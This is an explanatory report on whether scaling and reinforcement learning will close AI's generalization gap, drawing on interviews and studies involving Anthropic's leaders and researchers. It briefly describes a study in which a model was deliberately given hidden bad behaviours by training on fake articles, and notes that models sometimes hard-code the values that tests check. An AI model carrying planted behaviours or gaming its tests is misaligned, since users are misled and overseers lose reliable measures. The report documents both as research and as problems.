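# Anthropic's leaders and researchers on whether scaling and reinforcement learning will close AI's generalization gap

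## What is the generalization gap, and what do scaling laws say about it?

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series learn from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, but they apply what they learn in one field to other fields less reliably than people do. This shortfall is the generalization gap. Researchers disagree about whether training models with more computing power ("compute"), more data and more practice on tasks will close the gap, or whether closing it requires a new idea.

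Four people at Anthropic have argued the question in public, and they do not all agree. Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive, expects more of the same broad training to lead to "powerful AI", his term for systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work autonomously in many copies. Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, is a former theoretical physicist who helped discover the regularities that make AI progress partly predictable. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed the gap in a joint interview in May 2025, when Douglas was working on scaling up reinforcement learning and Bricken was studying what goes on inside models.

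### Few examples and unfamiliar tasks

The gap has two parts, sample efficiency and transfer. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a learner's performance on tasks it never trained on. A learner can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a program that mastered chess from a hundred games but could do nothing else would be very sample-efficient and show no transfer. If a model needed the whole internet to learn anything, but could then handle a kind of legal dispute nobody had written about, it would have poor sample efficiency and good transfer.

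Machine-learning textbooks use "generalization gap" more narrowly, to mean the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on fresh examples from the same source. That difference can be close to zero while the gap with people stays wide. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 16 billion words and saw no sign of overfitting except in the largest. By the textbook measure, the others generalized almost perfectly. But a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 370 years to read that much text.

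Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known description of the problem in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models generalize dramatically worse than people, and he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes every technique. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more to train on.

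The comparison covers both parts of the gap, with the hours illustrating sample efficiency and the career illustrating transfer. Both students do well in the contest, so contest results cannot show which one generalizes better. Sutskever thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, and that the field was returning to an age of research.

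### How a model learns

In pre-training, the first of two main phases of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text (a "token", roughly a word or part of one) across a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that developers score the model by taking the probability it gave to each correct next token, calculating the negative natural logarithm, and averaging the results. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

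In the second phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. Early on, people determined the reward by picking the better of two answers. Much recent RL uses checkable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The task setting, including the tools and scoring rule, is called an RL environment.

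Both phases change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged. A model that reads three examples of an invented code and then decodes a fourth has adapted to its current input, but only until the conversation ends. This report later discusses whether in-context learning can stand in for continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

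### The compute law of 2020

A scaling law is a measured formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, its data or its size. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI and with Amodei among them, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and found that loss fell smoothly as each of the three grew. For compute $C$, divided in the best way between model size and data, the fit was

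$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

The exponent is small, so loss falls steadily but slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a later study, reports nearly the same exponent, −1/20. Modern versions of the law usually add a minimum loss that scaling can't reduce, because text is never wholly predictable. The percentages then apply only to the part of the loss above that minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the result as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes give different slopes.

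The 2020 advice on how to spend compute has held up less well than the exponent. It was to put most of any increase into model size, so that ten times the compute would train a model five times larger on only about twice the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion, which means roughly three times as much of each for ten times the compute. The difference grows with scale. With a thousand times the compute, the amount of text would increase six or seven times under the 2020 advice and about thirty times under the 2022 advice.

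What do these formulas imply for sample efficiency? Kaplan and colleagues reported that larger models reach the same loss with fewer examples, and this is the part of the paper most favourable to the idea that scale closes the gap. Their combined formula for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens is

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D},$$

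where $N_c$, $D_c$ and the two exponents are fitted constants. Take a target loss of 2.7, which is close to the best that a model of 150 million parameters can do. With the fitted constants, that model needs about 15.6 billion tokens to get there. A model ten times larger needs about 1.4 billion, a saving of a factor of eleven. But the data term does not depend on size. An infinitely large model would still need about 1.2 billion tokens to reach the same loss. So on this formula growth buys a great deal of sample efficiency at first and then almost none, and the 2022 formula, which also has a separate term for data, has the same limit. Going past it means changing the constants, through better data or better algorithms. More compute for the same recipe will not do it.

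### Kaplan's case in 2025

Kaplan gave a talk titled *Human Level AI by 2030* at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada, in April 2025. He gave a fuller public statement in San Francisco that June, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, which argued that pre-training and RL both follow scaling laws (Kaplan, 2025). He showed the 2020 curves for pre-training and, for RL, cited earlier work by Andy Jones, who had studied the simple board game Hex with perhaps a single graphics processor and found that playing strength rose in straight lines as training compute grew. Kaplan attributed progress to researchers finding a systematic way to improve models and "turning that crank", not to their becoming cleverer.

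The talk then turned from loss to the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. At the time of the talk, time horizons were doubling about every seven months. An audience member asked how slow gains in loss could produce such fast growth. Kaplan guessed that long tasks depend on noticing and correcting one's own mistakes, so a model that catches one more error may get twice as far before it gets stuck. He added that "those are just words" and that the measured trend mattered more.

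Kaplan thought that what was still missing was "relatively simple". In his view, models need organizational knowledge, such as the context someone has after years inside a company, and memory to keep track of progress on a long task. They also need finer oversight, because RL works easily where right and wrong are clear, as in code and mathematics, and much less easily for good jokes, good poems or taste in research. He also wanted harder tasks and more kinds of data, up to robotics. Organizational knowledge and memory are closely related to learning on the job, which Sutskever's second student does well and a model with fixed weights does not.

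Asked how progress would continue outside coding, Kaplan described a laborious path on which developers keep building more varied, more complex and longer tasks and train models on all of them with RL. He called this "the worst case for AI progress" and expected the industry to pay for it if necessary. Better methods, such as AI supervisors that give detailed feedback partway through a task, would make it cheaper. This path needs very little transfer. If developers can build a training task for every kind of valuable work, a model can become useful everywhere while still generalizing like the first student. That is a weaker claim than Amodei's expectation that broad training will itself produce generalization, and the gap would remain wherever developers had not built a task.

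Kaplan was also confident in the scaling laws themselves. He said that when scaling had seemed to fail over the previous five years, the cause had been a mistake in training. Assuming a mistake is sensible for an engineer looking for bugs, but it is weaker as evidence for the laws because it makes a real break in the trend hard to recognize.

### What an average leaves out

Scaling laws describe average loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training text. A model can lower that average in many ways, so the average does not show which skills improved or whether any of them would carry over to a different task.

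In the 2020 study's one test of transfer, Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. Loss on these other texts fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution. The gap between them was small and roughly constant, though if anything it grew very slowly with model size. This gives the scaling view some support, since improvement on one kind of text carried over to the others without extra work, but larger models did not narrow the gap. The test was also mild, because books and encyclopedia articles are fairly similar to web pages, and predicting text is not the same as doing a job.

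### Pre-training in 2026

By 2025 attention had moved to RL, and there was little public evidence on whether pre-training was still improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models (models after pre-training and before RL) and proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

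Most of the fall in loss came late. Cotra and Denain (2026), in a METR analysis titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the models' training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also has some doubts about the measurement, because the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens along the way. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the decline sped up because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research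 at once. If so, part of the speedup comes from catching up and should not last.

Anthropic's loss curve bends at about the same time as OpenAI's, which makes it less convincing that OpenAI was purely catching up. Kaplan published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has come to dominate. More compute is not the main reason. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and is now also at Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, less than outsiders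 had assumed. In terms of the 2020 scaling law, the companies have reduced loss more by moving to better curves than by moving further along the old one.

That may be a gain in sample efficiency, but the published curves plot loss against date. Raschka would have preferred training compute on the horizontal axis, and we would also need the amount of data to tell whether a model now learns more from each token.

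Loss has also come apart from ability. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The figures from Kaplan's post, as 机器之心 gives them, are these:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
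| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so their losses are not comparable. Among OpenAI's models, o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost the same loss, and it also beat GPT-4.5, which predicted text better. Large-scale RL accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Pachocki had conceded as much in his post, where he names four limits, including advances outside pre-training, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

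Ivanov estimated this effect for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among those that reason at length before answering, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). So the 2020 law doesn't describe a large share of recent progress. Some of that progress may be real transfer from RL, and some may come from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, like the first student's 10,000 hours of practice. We can't separate the two using a combined benchmark score.

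## Why does Amodei expect broad training to generalize?

Amodei's expectation goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote at OpenAI. He described it to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dates the document to 2017, though he also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in mid-2018. It covered robotics and game-playing systems as well as language. In it, he argued that clever new techniques matter very little and that a short list of ingredients determines how capable a system becomes.

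Amodei recalled seven factors. Five are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale. Next-token prediction is one such objective, and RL towards a goal is another, whether a program or people judge the result. The other two factors concern numerical stability, meaning that the numbers inside the network stay in a range where training works. Amodei considers the hypothesis basically the same as that of "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued that general methods using more compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

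Breadth of data is the only one of the seven ingredients that directly concerns tasks a model never trained on. More compute, longer training and a stable network would also help a system that plays a single board game. So Amodei's case for transfer depends mainly on the effect of broad data, and his evidence comes from past events he saw firsthand.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of literary text, about a billion words by Amodei's recollection. Getting better at predicting that text did not make a model much better at predicting other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model began to generalize. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on an example it had never seen.

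Amodei told Patel that RL training is broadening as text training did. Developers started with contest mathematics, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks, so he expects RL to generalize too.

Douglas had drawn a similar comparison when he spoke to Patel in May 2025 in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. People used to train GPT-2-sized models further on single tasks, and each model became much better at its own task than at others. GPT-4, trained with far more compute and on far more varied data, then generalized better than those small models. Douglas expected RL to make the same transition as companies used more compute for it, and thought this would be "extremely obvious soon".

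Amodei stresses variety in training, while Douglas gives more weight to total compute. We can't tell from the history which mattered more, because both grew together. GPT-2 had about thirteen times as many parameters as GPT-1 and was also trained on broader data.

RL tasks also differ from text in ways that weaken the analogy. Broad training data took little effort to get for GPT-2 because people had already written the web, but somebody has to build each RL environment. Next-token prediction can also score any text, whereas only some tasks have a checkable reward. Even if breadth works the same way in RL, matching the breadth of a web scrape could take much more money and work, and it is unclear how many environments that would require.

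Douglas's best example of transfer was a version of Claude that Bricken had equipped with tools for inspecting another model's internal features, the patterns of activity that represent concepts. Colleagues at Anthropic had given a model a hidden flaw by training it on fake news articles claiming that AI models show 52 bad behaviours. The model adopted these behaviours, which included recommending chocolate in recipes and discouraging people from seeing a doctor. Human teams had three days to find the flaw, and one found it in 90 minutes. Bricken's agent also found it, working alone from the same instructions. It then tested its explanation by asking the model for a good tomato soup ingredient, and the model suggested chocolate. Douglas pointed out that Anthropic had never used RL to train Claude for this work.

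In this case, a model did an unfamiliar job. But Douglas also described the job as a mixture of science, language and coding, so it may be closer to combining familiar skills than to learning a new one. Without a comparison with a Claude that had no RL, we can't tell how much of the success came from RL rather than pre-training. In the same exchange, Bricken gave backtracking, or dropping a failed approach and trying another, as an example of a general skill that emerges in RL. He thought it was "not generalizing incredibly well" yet.

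Bricken and Douglas suggested a way that scale could improve transfer. Anthropic's studies of model internals had found that small models use separate neurons for different languages, while larger models share more concepts across languages. If a model stores an idea such as "hot" once, whatever it learns about it in French is also available in English. Bricken thinks a model that is too small has to cram in as much as it can and lacks room for broad generalizations. These findings are good evidence about concepts from pre-training, but they don't show whether practice on spreadsheets improves legal work.

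### Powerful AI and its date

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Amodei described what he expects this kind of training to produce. Besides outperforming Nobel Prize winners, powerful AI would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. Because his subject was what would happen after powerful AI arrived, he mostly assumed that it would arrive reasonably soon rather than arguing that it would.

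By February 2026, Amodei remembered this date as firmer than it was. He told Patel that he had said "2026, maybe 2027" in the essay, turning the earliest date he had thought possible into the expected one. Patel may have prompted this, since he had just attributed a forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 to Anthropic. A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had instead recalled writing in the essay that powerful AI was possibly one to two years away, which means 2027 or 2028 if counted from January 2026.

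In the February interview, Amodei put about 90% on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and later 95% or 99%. He said he had given the idea about even odds in 2019, when he first saw the scaling trends. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029. His 90% and 50% estimates together leave about a 40% chance of a slower path that takes three to ten years.

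About half of the missing 10% covers disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories. The other half is doubt about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He expected models to do the whole job of coding, which tests can check, within one or two years. Patel objected that this emphasis on checking suggested a lack of belief in generalization, since people get better at both kinds of task. Amodei answered that he was almost sure because Anthropic already saw substantial transfer from checkable tasks to others. His remaining technical doubt is that some skills may never transfer, even if many do.

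In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. But he also called generalization over millions of environments "mysterious and unpredictable", while arguing against people who think they can deduce that AI will seek power. Both claims can be true if average ability is predictable but particular behaviours are not. In that case, we can't use the trend to predict whether AI will also improve at a particular task it wasn't trained on, such as the novel.

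In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. This is a strong description of AI today, but it doesn't include a new date or probability for powerful AI.

### The objection about purpose-built environments

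In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) presents the case against Amodei's view as a dilemma. AI companies rely on a supply chain of firms that build RL environments, where models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day need.

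Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because a job consists of hundreds of such tasks, and it would not be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular lab prepares its slides and then another for the next small task.

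Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies need the environments only to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies' spending suggests that they expect poor generalization. The second reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but not for skills specific to one company.

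In the February interview, Patel put a similar objection to Amodei. He attributed it to Sutton but cautioned that Sutton might not accept his paraphrase. The objection is that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, plus custom environments, to learn Excel. If Sutton does hold this view, it would be awkward for Amodei, who sees Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as stating the same hypothesis as his own.

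Amodei replied that Anthropic wants its environments to be varied enough for the model to generalize. It does not try to cover every skill, just as it does not try to show a model every possible sentence in pre-training. He would not speak for other companies.

This reply answers part of the objection. A company that wanted breadth would also buy many environments, so their existence does not prove that models fail to generalize. Patel's dilemma also omits a middle case, in which skills transfer partially and each new environment still helps. But the companies' choice of environments is still evidence. A company seeking breadth should want tasks that differ as much as possible and should need fewer new ones as transfer improves, whereas one seeking coverage should buy environments for the most widely used office software, which is closer to what Patel describes.

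Douglas's forecasts in May 2025 also seemed to rely more on coverage. Patel asked whether a model would reliably do his taxes by the end of 2026, and Douglas said it depended on whether someone cared enough to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. Bricken was more open to the idea that a model could manage without special training. He also argued that people generalize less than we assume, because someone opening Photoshop for the first time would watch a demonstration. Patel replied that models surely get that much data on every task already. Kaplan's laborious path, in which developers keep building tasks for every kind of work, also relies on coverage.

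### What studies of transfer have measured

Patel had asked Douglas whether there was public evidence that RL on mathematics and code improves other abilities. Douglas cited an OpenAI paper in which doctors wrote marking criteria for answers to medical questions, and models did well at both answering and grading. If models can apply a marking scheme, developers can extend RL to subjects without a single right answer. But this doesn't show that training on one subject improves performance in another, which would require comparing medical answers before and after training on something else.

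Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made comparisons of that kind in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of the models that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models tuned with RL transferred their gains more consistently than models tuned to imitate worked solutions. To hold other factors fixed, the researchers then trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, solely on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained some copies to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another with RL, rewarding correct final answers. The table gives average scores in per cent, using the imitation copy that did best at mathematics.

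| Tests | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Little reasoning needed (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper's average for RL on other reasoning is listed as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. The planning test should be considered separately because its scores rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with RL and to 68.6 with imitation, and gains that large from such a low start may partly reflect learning to answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) documents this problem on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training, largely because the base model had not been following the answer template. RL then raised accuracy to 65%.

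If the planning test is excluded, RL on mathematics added about 26 points in mathematics, 9.5 in other reasoning and 7.5 on the tests that need little reasoning, so roughly a third of the gain carried over. Huan and colleagues instead divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This gives a higher figure for other reasoning, about 80%, but it falls to about 15% without the planning test.

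They also found that RL changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, and mostly at words that mattered for the task. On an instruction-following test, the divergence from the base model's predictions was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after one form of imitation. So part of RL's advantage is that it does less damage to what the model learned in pre-training. Even so, the result is better than Amodei's analogy with GPT-1 would suggest, since that analogy implies that RL on mathematics alone should hardly transfer at all.

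The choice of training subject matters as well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised the minimum in every other domain, by up to 25.9 points. Training on other subjects did not help with mathematics, and training on SQL, a database language, slightly hurt. Training in other domains never guaranteed more than 13% accuracy on SQL. If transfer is this uneven, adding more environments won't be enough unless developers know which ones teach skills that transfer.

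In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, came closer to the broad training Amodei has in mind. They trained an open-weight model on 363 long office tasks in 27 categories, such as spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing, with no software engineering. Its success rate on 40 similar tasks kept out of training rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. The rate also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix problems in real code repositories, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added about 112 lines of code on average, down from about 416.

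This is encouraging for Amodei, although the gains on code were much smaller than those on office tasks. The result also comes from a single training run, and before the RL stage the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Mehta and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two stages, so some of the better habits may come from Kimi. They also did not train a second model on fewer categories with the same amount of practice, which would test whether breadth produces transfer.

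The evidence is less favourable for the tasks Amodei has doubts about, those whose results can't easily be checked. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares RL on checkable problems with RL on open-ended chat, scored by a reward model (a second model trained to judge answers). Chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. But when a program did the checking, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whatever the prompts, and further improvement required the reward model. These were small models giving single answers without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for Claude. But it suggests that developers will need better judges as well as more checkable tasks to train models to write novels and research plans.

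## How far can RL with checkable rewards go?

When Douglas and Bricken spoke to Patel in May 2025, Douglas said that RL on language models had "finally worked" over the previous year. He thought there was now proof that, with the right feedback loop, RL could bring a model to expert human performance and reliability. So far the proof covered only competitive programming and mathematics. Models could handle very hard problems in those fields, but had not yet shown that they could work alone for long.

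Douglas used "feedback loop" to mean a reward that closely tracks whether the model succeeded. People choosing between two answers give a poor signal, partly because they tend to prefer longer ones. An answer key or a set of software tests gives a better one, though models sometimes work out what a test checks and write the expected value into the code. Douglas thought AI would probably do Nobel-winning science before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because science has more intermediate results to check.

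### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. In each step, the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, and a program marks every final answer right (1) or wrong (0). Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

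where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training changes the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. (The full procedure also rescales the scores and limits how much a single step can change the model.)

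Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the detour becomes more probable too. It takes many attempts to average such accidents out. Pre-training gives much denser feedback. Bricken described it as a reward at every token, since the model always learns how much probability it gave to the right one. A 12,000-token text gives 12,000 corrections in pre-training, while an RL attempt of the same length gives one score. That score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.01 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

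If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Douglas therefore stressed that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For 100 attempts, that chance is about 10% when $p$ is 0.1% and nearly 100% when $p$ is 10%.

This is why pre-training matters so much for RL. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program by chance, but a pre-trained one already solves some of the easier tasks. Douglas contrasted this with RL systems from around 2017, which made almost no progress for a long time while they learned the basics. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, could start from random weights because one player wins each game, so it always had a reward to learn from.

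Problems can also become too easy. If all 16 attempts succeed, the scores are again zero. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. So a model uses up its training problems as it improves, and developers have to keep finding harder ones.

### Buying compute or paying people

Patel asked whether developers would have to build a structured course for every skill, which might take a decade. Douglas called this a question of efficiency. A developer can pay people to split a task into graded steps, as teachers do with homework, or pay for more compute and let the model keep trying until it earns a single reward at the end.

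Suppose a task has three stages, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task in only 0.1% of attempts, so a developer who rewards only the final result needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. If people build a check for each stage and the model practises the stages separately, it needs about 10 attempts per stage, or 30 in all. The checks save a lot of compute, but people have to design them. Douglas inferred that companies in 2025 were spending more on compute than on this kind of work by comparing the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia with that of Scale AI, which sold training data.

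Kourabi and the analyst Dylan Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more than 35 companies had started selling environments. A copy of a website for agents to practise on often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. The total is millions of dollars, which is little for a company of its size, and OpenAI can reuse the copies for later models.

Coding environments are easier to produce in bulk. One automated pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and kept the 21,336 that passed its filters. Each fixed at least one failing test without breaking the others. Programmers had already written the tests, so setting up the reward took almost no extra work. In medicine, law or finance, AI developers hire professionals to write the tasks and the marking criteria.

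Compute was not yet a tight limit on RL in May 2025. Patel asked why companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model and only about $1 million on RL, a figure he recalled from a post by Amodei. Douglas said companies wanted to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run. He compared this to delaying a space mission until there is a better engine, because the later ship will arrive first. He expected RL budgets to grow quickly, and noted that OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1. He also said that a model learning biology from experiments has to wait for cells to grow, a limit that money can't easily remove.

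### Teaching every job separately

Douglas and Bricken also expected AI to transform office work even if transfer stayed poor. Douglas said current algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work if developers had enough of the right data. Bricken expected this within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". They thought white-collar salaries were large enough that the effort would easily pay for itself.

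A rough calculation supports them on total cost. In his interview with Amodei, Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. A million environments at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion, or 0.04% of that. The true cost would be higher, because $20,000 covers only a copy of a website, not the training compute, experts or upkeep. But even a cost a hundred times higher would be only 4% of one year's wages.

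The weakness, as in Patel's macrophage example, is that an environment for a task specific to one workplace may never repay its cost. A company could automate the common parts of a job and still need a person for the rest. Kourabi and Patel expect roughly this in the near term. They think AI will assist experts and is more likely to replace people in repetitive work such as call centres.

The fallback, like Kaplan's laborious path, would work around the generalization gap without closing it, because somebody would have to build another course for each new kind of task. So even if AI spread through office work, that would not by itself show that models had learned to generalize.

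### Does RL teach anything new?

Patel raised with Douglas a finding by Tsinghua University researchers that seemed to undercut the whole approach. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass-at-k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

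Which model ranks higher can depend on how many attempts each gets. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average score on one attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but their base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of harder mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share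 solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. In code, where a program has to pass every test, guessing is very unlikely to work. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did learn to solve problems that its base model could not.

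Douglas replied that the study used Llama and Qwen models and probably far less compute for RL than had gone into pre-training. He treats compute as a rough measure of how much new knowledge training can add. He saw nothing in RL itself that prevents models from gaining new knowledge, since DeepMind's game-playing systems had gone beyond human knowledge using RL alone. Bricken added that even a monkey at a typewriter would eventually produce Shakespeare, so reliability is valuable in itself.

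Douglas's point about budgets is fair. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. But in the Tsinghua experiments, more training made coverage worse, so Douglas's argument works only if that trend reverses at larger scale. Yue and colleagues left open whether it would. The comparison with Go is weaker, because self-play always produces a winner, while a language model may never find a solution to a hard problem. Douglas later suggested the pass-at-k question as a good research topic.

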